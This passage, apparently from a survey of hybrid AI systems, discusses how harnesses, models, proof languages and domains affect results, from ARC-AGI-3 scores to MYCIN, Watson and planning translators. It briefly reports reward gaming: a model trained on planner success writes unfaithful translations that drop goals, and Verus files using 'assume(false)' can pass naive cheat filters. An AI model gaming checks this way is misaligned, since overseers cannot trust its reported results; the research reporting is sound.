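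OpenAI had found the cause in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low score to two rules in the harness. The code discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, as the bug-fixing harness above did. Keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with summaries raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut output tokens to about a sixth.

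OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models were better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra confirmed the size of the effect. The two organisations still disagree about which setup to use for comparisons. OpenAI recommends testing with the same settings as its products. ARC Prize wants the same minimal harness for every company, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in it. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups.

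Comparing models over time requires checking which harness produced each score. The results table lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6, from the standard harness, and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6, from the adapter. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, so most of the improvement appears with the harness held constant, and the adapter adds another 37 points. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role.

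The adapter contains no knowledge about any of the games, which probably explains why it works on games its developers had never seen. By contrast, The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness of game-specific strategies scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

Independent entrants in the ARC Prize competition also concentrated on memory. The winner of the paper contest, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a harness around an open model in which each agent tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. The agent then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the conversation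 grows too long. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. Frieder also compressed the model, adapted the software that runs it and trained it on records of earlier runs, and credits the result to the combination of all these choices.

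## Replacing the model or the formal tool inside a working system

Language models improve quickly, so people who run a hybrid system often want to replace its model and keep everything else. The task stays the same, but the other parts contain assumptions about the old model. The prompt may warn against mistakes that only the old model made. The parser, the code that extracts an answer from the model's text, relies on a certain format. The threshold for abstaining depends on how the old model's confidence related to its accuracy.

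A system that relies on retries can get worse when its model is replaced by a better one. Suppose the old model in the farm-puzzle program writes unusable equations in a random 20 per cent of its attempts. With three retries, all four attempts fail for only 0.2⁴ = 0.16 per cent of puzzles. Suppose the new model fails on only 5 per cent of puzzles, but fails on those every time. Retrying doesn't help with them, so the program leaves 5 per cent of puzzles unsolved, about thirty times as many as before. Repeated translations in CPUNeSy had the same weakness.

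### Moving a harness to another model

In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) built separate harnesses for several models that repair security vulnerabilities in software. Each build started from a single agent with a shell and a task description. A strong model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, then read records of the weaker model's attempts and proposed edits to its harness. The build kept an edit only if it raised the success rate on separate test tasks.

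Two models from the same family needed quite different harnesses. In 45 per cent of its attempts, Gemma-4-31B ran out of steps or time before submitting a repair, mostly because it kept repeating the same command. Its new harness interrupts it after three repeats and restarts it with a note on what it has found so far. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B stopped early, after a median of 16 steps, usually with a wrong repair or none. Its harness does not let it finish until a tool has rebuilt the program, rerun the attack and reported that the attack no longer works.

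On SEC-bench, a set of 200 real vulnerabilities, the larger model's success rate rose from 45.5 to 77.7 per cent and the smaller one's from 4.8 to 40.8 per cent. The smaller model's harness also contained a guard against repeated commands, but removing it had no measurable effect.

Lbath and colleagues then gave some of these harnesses to other models, and two other groups ran similar tests. Huang, Wang and colleagues (*MemoHarness*, 2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and used it unchanged with six more models. Park, Kim and colleagues (*AutoSaddler*, 2026) tuned one with Claude Opus 4.6 on GAIA2, which simulates a smartphone, and passed it to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how much each receiving model's success rate changed compared with its original harness.

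| Test | Tasks | Harness built for | Model that received it | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | 200 | Muse-Glimmer-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | −12.2 |
| SEC-bench | 200 | Gemma-4-31B | Nemotron-3.5 | −3.0 |
| SEC-bench | 200 | Gemma-4-E4B | Nemotron-3.5 | 0 |
| SEC-bench | 200 | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | +24.5 |
| GAIA2 | 300 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +5.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 18 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-4.1 | +3.8 |
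| Terminal-Bench | 18 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 18 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 18 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Qwen3.5-397B | +8.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 18 | GPT-5.3-Codex | DeepSeek-V3.2 | +11.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 18 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | +23.3 |

Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.8 points across seven models, including GPT-5.3-Codex itself, which gained 8.4. The other six gained 10.0 on average. With only 18 tasks, each task accounts for 5.6 points, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet each gained less than that. The other six models all improved, which is stronger evidence than any one gain, although they all worked on the same tasks.

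*HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026), a fourth test, also found that a harness can transfer. The researchers tuned a harness for four cooperating agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. With this harness, Qwen3.5-9B solved about 70 per cent of the tasks, Gemma-4-E4B solved 69 per cent and Ornith-1.5-9B solved 50 per cent. Without a harness, each model failed most of the tasks. Ornith-1.5-9B did worse than Gemma-4-E4B, which comes from a different model family, even though Ornith-1.5-9B is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B.

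These results disagree partly because the models had different amounts of room to improve. Under the net-gain formula, a harness can turn few successes into failures when the model rarely succeeds, as on ALFWorld. But room to improve does not explain the largest loss. GPT-OSS-120B solved about 60 per cent of SEC-bench with its original harness, compared with 87.5 per cent for Muse-Glimmer-30B. It had plenty of room to improve, yet it lost 12.2 points with the stronger model's harness.

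The content of the harness probably matters more. When Claude Opus 5.5 built a harness for GPT-OSS-120B, it noticed that the model kept corrupting source files by editing them with shell commands. It added an `apply_patch` tool, which matched how the model expected to make edits. Together with other changes, this raised the success rate by 32.2 points. A harness built around another model's editing habits might well lack such a tool, but this is a guess, because Lbath and colleagues do not trace the cause of the loss.

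General working procedures, such as testing a repair before submitting it, should carry over more easily. MemoHarness also adjusts its harness to each task by looking up similar past cases, so a lesson from one task does not have to apply to all of them. Park and colleagues found that edits to tools and control code broke 8 per cent of previously successful tasks, compared with 17 per cent for edits to prompts and other text. Both kinds of edit fixed a little over half of the failures. The study kept the model fixed, so it is only indirect evidence about which edits still work after a change of model.

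Lbath and colleagues conclude that each model gains most from its own harness. Their evidence is that Gemma-4-31B gained 24.5 points from the harness built for Muse-Glimmer and 32.2 from the one built for Gemma. However, Muse-Glimmer built the first harness and Claude Opus 5.5 built the second. When Muse-Glimmer built a harness for Gemma, the gain was 26.7 points, only 2.2 more than from the harness it had built for itself. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the skill of the builder. Muse-Glimmer gained nothing from its own harness, solving 87.5 per cent of the tasks with or without it.

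Rebuilding may still be sensible because it has become cheap. The build for Gemma-4-31B used 190 practice attempts, and the calls to Claude cost about $22. That excludes the cost of running Gemma, including the test runs used to decide which edits to keep.

### Models trained inside a harness

A model fits its harness more closely if it has trained on records from that harness. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a method that alternates between tuning the harness and training Qwen3.5-9B further. In one version the model learns from records of its own successful runs, and in another it learns by reinforcement, from rewards for solved tasks. On 102 shell tasks, the combined changes to model and harness raised the number solved from 78 to 88 with the first version and to 90 with reinforcement.

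The CoTrace team then tested the models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs not used in the tuning. They ran each model both in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness from another group, and in the harness developed alongside that model.

| Model | In mini-swe-agent | In its own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| Trained on successful runs | 24.7% | 35.0% |
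| Trained by reinforcement | 36.7% | 41.0% |

With the same weights, the model trained on successful runs solved 74 bugs in the unfamiliar harness and 105 in its own. In the unfamiliar harness it ended 155 of its 300 attempts without submitting any change to the code, compared with 64 in its own. Of the changes it submitted, 74 of 145 (51 per cent) were correct in the unfamiliar harness and 105 of 236 (44 per cent) in its own. Its own harness helped because the model submitted changes in more attempts, although those changes were no more likely to be correct.

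Training also did some harm that the harness could not undo, since this model scored below the original Qwen in both columns. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, in the harness that tuning started from, it solved an average of 18.3 of 89 tasks, about the same as the original model's 18.7, despite the gain on the 102 practice tasks.

Changing the harness does less damage when the new one is similar to the old one. The CoTrace team compared a model before and after training on the practice tasks, using two successive versions of its harness. Training raised the score from 78 to 82 in the older version and from 82 to 86 in the newer one, a gain of four tasks in each.

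The performance of much stronger models also depends on their harness, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports a test on 100 tasks that involve proving software correct in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 when the agent ran on Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, but only 67 to 70 when it ran on OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

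### Rules that help only some models

Replacing the model can also make hand-written parts unnecessary. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, present VerIbmc, a system that proves facts about C programs with loops. To do so it needs a loop invariant that meets three conditions. The invariant must be true before the loop starts, every pass through the loop must keep it true, and once the loop ends it must imply the fact to be proved. Consider this program:

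```
x = 1; y = any whole number;
while (x <= 10) { y = 10 - x; x = x + 1; }
assert y < 10;
```

VerIbmc handles it in three phases:

- **Phase 0.** ESBMC, an existing verification tool, tries to prove the assertion without help. Here it cannot decide.
- **Phase 1.** Ordinary code lists simple comparisons between the variables and the constants 0, 1 and 10, at most 60 in this case. ESBMC keeps those that are true before the loop and after every pass, including x ≥ 1. They are not enough to prove that y < 10.
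- **Phase 2.** A language model receives the program and the comparisons sorted so far, and proposes an invariant. In the example it proposes "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". ESBMC rejects this because y can start at any value. The code then splits the proposal in two and checks each half. It discards y = 0 and keeps "x = 1 or x + y = 11".

When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so x = 1 is impossible and x + y must be 11. Therefore y = 11 − x is at most 0, and the assertion holds. The model's proposal was wrong as a whole, but the code extracted the useful half.

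Phase 0 settled 114 of the 499 test problems and Phase 1 another 75, without a language model. To measure how much the symbolic part contributes, Pirzada and colleagues also ran a version that omits Phase 1 and accepts the model's proposals only as a whole. They ran this version once and the full system three times.

| Model | Solved without the symbolic part | Solved by the full system, mean of three runs | Difference |
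|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 336 | +29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 350 | +22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 380 | 381 | +1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 | +15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 429 | +1 |

Pirzada and colleagues give slightly different figures in their analysis of the phases, with a gain of 36 problems for Llama-3.1-8B and none for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures match the first run of the full system once problems that ESBMC could solve only by ignoring C's integer size limits are excluded. Their main results table shows a gain of 3 for GPT-OSS-120B because it compares the best of three runs with a single run.

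The strongest model gained almost nothing from the symbolic part because it could find the simple comparisons on its own. With that model, the full system took 5.2 hours over the whole test and the reduced version took 4.7. With Llama, the full system was faster, at 8.6 hours compared with 10.0. The experiment does not show which piece of the symbolic part helped the weaker models, because the reduced version lacks both the listed comparisons and the splitting of proposals.

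Another hand-written part of VerIbmc had the opposite pattern. It tries four styles of prompt, scores each by how many usable facts it produces, and continues with the best two. GPT-OSS-120B solved 10 fewer problems with this scheme than in its best run without it, and Llama solved 57 fewer. Pirzada and colleagues think the answer format was too elaborate for Llama to follow reliably. Developers therefore can't assume that more structure will help a weaker model.

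Changing the model in VerIbmc affects how many problems the system solves but shouldn't let a wrong invariant through, because ESBMC checks the program itself, as Frama-C does in LORIS. In a system that translates problems, a new model can introduce new mistakes that nothing detects.

### Changing the proof language

The formal tool can change while the model stays the same. In vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification, and a language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 12,504 such specifications in three languages. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus verifies Rust programs, and Lean is the proof checker from earlier sections. Models succeeded on 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the Lean tasks.

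One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the output to be a valid list whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. In Dafny and Verus, this requirement is attached to the program, and a solver tries to prove it automatically. The model has to supply hints, such as loop invariants, where the solver fails. In Lean, the requirement is a separate theorem, and the model must write the proof as a series of steps, called tactics. Some tactics automate much of the proof, but the model has to choose them.

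This difference probably explains some of Lean's low score, but it can't explain the 38-point gap between Dafny and Verus, which both rely on automatic solvers. That gap is more than twice the one between Verus and Lean. The tasks also differ in detail. In the binary addition task, the Lean version stores digits as integers of any size, while the Verus version uses 8-bit integers, as a real Rust program might. Bursuc and colleagues also say their Verus prompt might have worked better with examples from Verus's standard library.

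The three percentages do not come from identical sets of tasks. A language model translated many of the specifications between languages, and another model checked the translations. When Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample, they found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, because the translation had lost something or the original was incomplete. The success rate also depends heavily on the source of the tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports success rates within Lean of 12.9 per cent on a set of tasks about large-number arithmetic, 25.4 per cent on a curated set called Verina, and 44.2 per cent on tasks that came from Verus, counting a task as solved if any of nine models solved it.

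The code around the verifier also has to change with the language. Bursuc and colleagues used the same basic loop for every language, in which the model submits a file, the verifier checks it and the model gets up to five attempts to fix errors (ten on the large-number tasks). But they wrote separate prompts and separate checks for cheating for each language. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Verus, `assume(false)` makes the verifier accept anything after it, since everything follows from a false assumption. A filter that searched only for `sorry` would count a Verus file containing `assume(false)` as a success.

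Scores have risen since then, though nobody seems to have rerun the same tasks in all three languages. In DafnyBench, an older test, models must restore the proof hints removed from Dafny programs. Bursuc and colleagues report that success on such tasks rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 68 per cent came from the best single model in the original study, while the 96 per cent combines the successes of several models. The best single model in the newer test reached about 89 per cent.

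Some of the remaining gains in Dafny come from knowledge that would not carry over to Lean. DafnyPro (2026) scored 86.2 per cent on DafnyBench with a component that supplies proof hints and 76.2 per cent without it. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system in which the model revises its work using the verifier's feedback, without a library of task-specific hints. Its models improved by 25 to 33 per cent over 15 rounds of revision. This method should be easier to move to another language because it only needs a verifier that reports errors.

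Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both solved all 100 Lean software tasks from FORALL-LEAN-AGENT under the benchmark's rules. Excluding proofs that rely on axioms outside a stricter list lowers the count to 96 for Opus 5 at its highest tested reasoning setting, 89 for Opus 5 at a low setting, and 89 for Fable 5.

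## Moving a system to a new domain or a new kind of data

When a system's task changes, rather than only its model or solver, the damage depends on the kind of change. The problems may get longer but otherwise stay the same. The system may move to a new domain, for example from blood infections to aircraft wings. Or it may receive a new kind of data, such as laser scans instead of photographs, which the part that reads the input cannot handle.

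### Longer problems of the same kind

A hybrid can often solve longer problems than its neural network saw in training, because a rule that is correct for one step stays correct however often a program repeats it. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2023) tested this with nested brackets in *A Hybrid System for Systematic Generalization in Simple Arithmetic Problems*. Their network reads an expression such as ((21−6)×2) and writes `15_(21-6)`, the value of the innermost bracket followed by the bracket itself. A few lines of ordinary code, called the combiner, then replace (21−6) with 15 and return (15×2) to the network. This repeats until only a number remains.

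They trained the network on expressions with one or two nested operations and tested the system on up to ten. They also trained a similar network to give the final result in one step, and asked GPT-3.5 for the result directly. The table shows the percentage of the hybrid's answers that were fully correct, then the percentage of correct characters for all three systems.

| Nested operations | Hybrid, fully right | Hybrid, characters | Network alone, characters | GPT-3.5, characters |
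|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.1 | 98.0 |
| 2 | 89.8 | 93.8 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 91.4 | 47.4 | 59.0 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 39.0 |
| 8 | 69.0 | 81.6 | 40.8 | 35.0 |
| 10 | 63.4 | 74.1 | 39.7 | 31.0 |

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its column is only of historical interest. The comparison with the network alone is more useful because that network was trained on the same data and failed at the third or fourth operation.

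The hybrid still becomes less accurate as the number of steps grows. A success rate of 63.4 per cent over ten steps is equivalent to about 95.5 per cent per step, and the combiner does nothing to stop errors from accumulating. It collects 100 outputs from the network, discards those in the wrong format and uses the most frequent of the rest. If the network usually gives 16 for 21−6, the combiner inserts 16. The vote mainly prevents runs from halting. With a single output per step, 76.5 per cent of the ten-operation runs halted on a malformed output, and only 8.9 per cent ended with the right answer.

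The long expressions were also unusually simple. No intermediate result had more than two digits, and each level of brackets held a single operation, so only the length was new.

Errors do not pile up if an exact component checks every step. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper by Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, describes such a system for syllogisms, which are arguments made of statements like "all a are b" and "some a are not b". The system has to prove a statement from about 40 premises. On its own, the prover tries intermediate statements in no particular order, which is very slow when the proof needs a long chain of the form "all a are b, all b are c, all c are d". To help it, one fine-tuned language model picks the premises that the proof should need, and another suggests a statement that could lead to a contradiction. If the prover fails with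 the chosen premises, it starts again with all of them.

To test changes of length, the researchers left either the longest or the shortest chains out of the training data. Leaving out the longest made little difference. GPT-4o-mini picked exactly the right premises for 82 per cent of long problems, compared with 83 per cent when it had trained on long ones too. Leaving out the shortest cut its accuracy on short problems from 98 to 76 per cent. Some of this loss is harmless, because in about 9 per cent of cases the model only added premises that the proof did not need. But for one type of syllogism its accuracy fell from 91 to 20 per cent. A network trained only on long arguments may therefore fail on their simplest parts, so moving to longer problems is not always harder than moving to shorter ones.

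These mistakes added few steps compared with the number the models saved. Without a model, the prover needed about 500,000 steps (10^5.7) for a typical proof. It needed about 250 (10^2.4) with models trained on chains of all lengths, and about 500 or 1,300, depending on the model, with those that had never seen short chains. A bad suggestion wastes some steps but can't make a false statement provable.

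That guarantee depends on a small piece of code that restricts the models' choice to premises the user supplied. When the models chose wrongly, they often invented premises that were not in the list, and a prover that accepted these could prove anything. The saving in steps is also less general than it looks, because it leaves out the computation inside the language models and the baseline is a deliberately simple prover. The test contained only statements that can be proved. For any other statement, the program has to finish the full search before it can report that no proof exists.

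### MYCIN without the medicine

MYCIN's builders believed they had kept its medical knowledge separate from its inference engine, the program that applies the rules. If so, somebody could replace the rules about infections with rules about another subject and get a working adviser on that subject. The engine works backwards from a goal. To find a diagnosis, it searches for rules that conclude with one, then for other rules that could establish their conditions, and prompts the user when no rule can.

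In the autumn of 1974 Bill van Melle, who worked on the project, tried using the engine to diagnose car faults. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, a chapter in the project's account of its work, describes how he used the service manual for a 1975 Pontiac to write 15 rules for diagnosing a broken horn. One rule, slightly simplified, recommends replacing the relay if the horn is silent, the relay clicks when the driver presses the button, and a test lamp connected to a certain terminal stays dark.

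The inference engine's method worked unchanged, but its code was less general than its builders had thought. In several places they had taken shortcuts, such as using the word "organism" to mean "cause". The horn problem was also too simple to test much of the program. It involved only one object, and it needed no certainty factors because every rule was definite.

Van Melle later built EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN", by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN. Programmers call such a program a shell. EMYCIN kept the form of the rules, the backward search, the explanations of its reasoning and the context tree, a hierarchy of the objects in a case. Most of the new work went into tools for people who write rules. In a sample session in the chapter, the user creates an adviser for business problems and gives it one rule, that a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees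 should use a large computer. The adviser recommends a large computer for IBM. Asked later about an inventory problem at Stanford, it reports that it could not reach a conclusion, because nobody had written a rule about inventory.

SACON was a harder test. It advised engineers on using MARC, a program that simulates stress in structures such as aircraft wings and bridges (Bennett and Engelmore, *Experience Using EMYCIN*). MARC offered so many options that an engineer needed about a year to learn them. SACON's context tree held a structure, its parts, the loads on each part and the components of each load. SACON used these to estimate the worst stresses and choose among 36 types of analysis. One of its rules concludes that metal fatigue is a concern if the part is metal, the engineer can tolerate an error of 5 to 30 per cent, the stress is above 0.9 on a relative scale, and the load repeats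 between 1,000 and 10,000 times.

Bennett and Engelmore report that the engine, the explanations and the question answering needed no significant reprogramming. The remaining medical bias was mostly in the text of the prompts and the advice. The handling of uncertainty did change, because SACON did not use certainty factors. Its builders instead made the stress estimates deliberately pessimistic so that the rules could state their conclusions as certain.

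Developers had to encode the knowledge for each domain from scratch. SACON's 170 rules took about four person-months, or roughly four hours per rule, and half of that time was the expert's. A second adviser, CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders, took about 60 person-hours over three days for 63 rules.

| | SACON | CLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Structural engineering | Bleeding disorders |
| Rules | 170 | 63 |
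| Work to build it | About four person-months | About 60 person-hours |
| Time per rule | About four hours | About one hour |
| Source of the knowledge | An expert on MARC | A third-year medical student |
| Certainty factors | Not used | Used |

CLOT may have taken a quarter of the effort partly because EMYCIN's tools had improved since the earlier project, and partly because CLOT was a prototype that no experienced doctor had refined. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much easier it is to move a system within medicine than out of it. Bennett and Engelmore suspected that the remaining work would go faster with the structure in place, but had not tested this. They give no accuracy figures for either system, so their chapter is stronger evidence that the shell could express the new knowledge than that the advice was good.

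All these programs also did the same kind of job, collecting facts about a case and recommending something. In *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs*, van Melle (1979) lists several areas of medicine and one of engineering. Bennett and Engelmore suspected that when a knowledge base was hard to build, a poor choice of reasoning steps was as likely to be the cause as the form of the rules. In SACON, the steps lead from load to stress to type of analysis. No shell supplied these steps, so the engineers had to work them out with the expert before they could write most of the rules.

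*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for SOAR, an old engine that repeatedly proposes possible actions, selects one and applies it. The model writes the rules from a description in ordinary language, SOAR runs them, and a second call to a language model uses the record of the run to suggest corrections. More than 86 per cent of the attempts produced working rules, but the best rules needed about twice as many steps as the optimal solution.

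This removes much of the typing that made SACON laborious to build, but the experiment is a weak test of moving to a new domain. Yuan and colleagues tested only one kind of puzzle, measuring out a volume of water with jugs of different sizes. The system's reference library already contained fragments of SOAR rules for that puzzle, and its store of examples started from a standard solution, neither of which a structural engineer building a system like SACON would have had.

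### Watson from quiz questions to patients

IBM's Watson is a well-known case of trying to move a question-answering system to a new domain. It won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 against two of the strongest human players. The system generated candidate answers from a large collection of text, scored each with many separate algorithms, and used a trained model to combine each answer's scores into one confidence value. It had over 100 core components, according to *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012), and more than two dozen researchers and engineers built them in under four years.

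Ferrucci and Brown describe how to move such a system. The team starts with a version that runs, and then repeats a cycle:

1. Train the statistical components, and the model that combines them, on questions from the new domain.
2. Run the system on questions it has not seen.
3. Have experts check the answers, since the system may find a correct one that the answer key lacks.
4. Sort the errors by type and estimate how much accuracy would improve if each type disappeared.
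5. Add new texts or invent new algorithms for the types that matter most, and keep whatever raises the score.

The fourth step protects the team from what they call "mole whacking", or fixing one narrow problem after another, often with a rule that works only in that domain. The fifth takes the most effort. In their account, a new domain needs new inventions as well as new data, because some problems have no known solution. They expected this effort to shrink as the stock of algorithms grew, but the paper includes no measurements of whether it did.

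Medical questions needed a new layer of reasoning as well as medical texts. A quiz answer usually stands in a single document. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, give a question where it does not. A 32-year-old woman has type 1 diabetes, worsening kidney failure and a haemoglobin level of 9 g/dL, and her red blood cells are of normal size. What is the problem? The reasoning runs as follows:

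- Her haemoglobin is low, so she has anaemia. Her red cells are of normal size, so it is the type known as normocytic anaemia.
- The kidneys produce the hormone erythropoietin, so a patient with kidney failure may lack it.
- A lack of erythropoietin causes normocytic anaemia, which makes it the most likely explanation.

WatsonPaths finds the relevant facts in the question and makes each one a node in a graph. It then asks Watson smaller questions, such as what type 1 diabetes causes, and adds the answers as new nodes. The initial strength of each link between nodes is Watson's confidence, and a probabilistic calculation over the whole graph determines which answer has the most support.

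Watson was thus reused as a subroutine, but much of the system around it was new and medical. The system needed a dictionary of medical terms, rules that recognise negation, and rules that compare a laboratory value with the normal range to turn "9 g/dL" into "low haemoglobin". Lally and colleagues expected the errors of the dictionary, the parser and the rules to compound, so they also trained a model on questions in which medical students had marked the relevant facts. On new questions, 71 per cent of the facts this part extracted were correct, and it found 65 per cent of those it should have found. If it missed facts independently and a diagnosis needed three of them, it would find all three only 27 per cent of the time (0.65³).

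The team also had to refit Watson's confidence scores, which are reliable only if the training questions resemble the ones Watson will receive. It had no such training set for the small medical questions, but it had complete cases with known diagnoses, and it used these to train another model to correct the final confidences. This is the same approach as calibrating a whole pipeline on its final answer.

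Lally and colleagues reported that WatsonPaths was more accurate than Watson alone on practice questions for medical exams. But the questions were multiple choice, so the system never had to generate the diagnosis itself.

The record in hospitals is much less encouraging. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported four years after the quiz show that the predicted revolution in medicine had not arrived. Scientific American's 2017 investigation, *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that IBM had published no scientific papers on how Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, affected doctors and patients. It also found that the recommendations came from training by human overseers, although the marketing suggested that the system produced them through its own analysis of medical studies and records. People had therefore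 supplied the domain knowledge by hand, as they did for MYCIN.

*IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*, a commentary on the trade site Telecare Aware, reports that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas dropped its own Watson project after spending $62 million. These accounts do not separate technical failure from poor management or overselling. They also concern products that shared Watson's name but differed from WatsonPaths, so they can't show that WatsonPaths' methods failed. They do show that a good score on exam questions does not guarantee useful advice on a ward.

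### Planning models that learn from a solver

Planning problems allow a cleaner test of what a new vocabulary does, because a classical planner works the same way whatever the objects and actions are called. In BlocksWorld, a standard set of puzzles, a robot arm has to stack blocks in a given order. Mystery BlocksWorld contains the same puzzles with the names of the objects and actions disguised. LLM+P, which uses a language model to translate each puzzle for a planner, solved 87 per cent of BlocksWorld tasks with GPT-4o but only 37 per cent of the disguised ones, and the whole loss came from the translation.

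These figures come from *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attempt to train a better translator without human examples. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes each puzzle in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, specifying the possible actions, the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planner then tries to solve the puzzle, and training rewards the model when the planner succeeds. This looks ideal for moving to new domains, since a planner gives feedback on any subject that PDDL can express and nobody has to label anything.

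However, a model can earn the reward with an unfaithful translation. If the task is to put A on B and B on C, the model can write only "A on B" as the goal, and the planner will find a plan more easily. Compared with untrained LLM+P, training on solver success alone raised the share of translations the planner solved from 35.5 to 39.8 per cent, but lowered the share that were both solved and faithful from 28.3 to 25.6 per cent.

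In their full method, the same model also predicts whether the planner will succeed and repairs translations after an error. Across four planning domains, 70.8 per cent of its translations were solvable and 66.3 per cent were also faithful. The researchers then tested the trained model, without further training, on ProntoQA's logic questions and on two other tests, trip planning and meeting scheduling. The table gives the percentage solved.

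| Method | ProntoQA | Trip planning | Calendar scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning in prose | 66 ± 4.7 | 8 ± 2.7 | 34 ± 4.7 |
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 4 ± 2.0 | 16 ± 3.7 | 12 ± 3.2 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 90 ± 3.0 | 48 ± 5.0 | 40 ± 4.9 |

The gains on ProntoQA and trip planning are far larger than the error ranges, but the 6-point gain over prose on calendar scheduling is not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training improved the handling of constraints in general, but the table leaves out the same Qwen model before training, which is the comparison needed to settle this. They also measured faithfulness only in the four planning domains, where reference versions exist.

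The study's tables are also inconsistent in one place. In one table, the method without its success predictor solved no Mystery BlocksWorld tasks, while in another, what appears to be the same version produced faithful solutions for 13 per cent of them. The two versions may differ in some detail, but the inconsistency is a reason to wait for a second study before relying on the transfer result.

### Driving planners and rare scenes

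A driving planner chooses a car's path and speed from a map and a list of nearby road users supplied by a separate perception system. nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded city traffic, tests planners by having them drive in simulation. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) reported in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that hand-written rules did better in these simulations than the learned planners of the time.

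One rule-based planner for self-driving cars follows the centre of the lane. At each moment it considers 15 options, combining five speeds up to the speed limit with three positions, on the centre line or a metre to either side. It simulates each option, scores it for collisions, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. The planner scored about 93 out of 100, compared with about 76 for a standard car-following formula and about 50 for a purely learned planner. The hybrid that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge adds a network that adjusts only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The network made the planned path a much better forecast of what the human driver had done, but did not change the driving score.

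This planner works well in ordinary traffic because the lane ahead is usually usable. If a broken-down car blocks the lane, none of the 15 options leads past it, because a one-metre shift is not enough to clear a car almost two metres wide. interPlan, a 2024 extension of nuPlan, adds scenes such as roadworks, accidents and pedestrians who step into the road. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners could handle these scenes safely. The best result came from another hybrid, in which a language model chooses the manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and rules compute the path.

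The domain seemed unchanged, because the streets, the car and the traffic law were the same and only the mix of situations differed. The rules had a limitation that rarely matters in everyday traffic, so a high average score did not reveal it.

Learned planners have since caught up on ordinary scenes. Diffusion Planner (2025) came close to the rule-based planner's nuPlan scores without any rules, and slightly exceeded them with a rule-based step to refine its output.

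### New sensors and new kinds of data

A lidar measures distances by sweeping laser beams over its surroundings, and returns a cloud of points. Neural networks find cars in these clouds and draw a box around each. Moving a detector to a different lidar or country is a smaller change than moving it from photographs to lidar, but it can still ruin the results.

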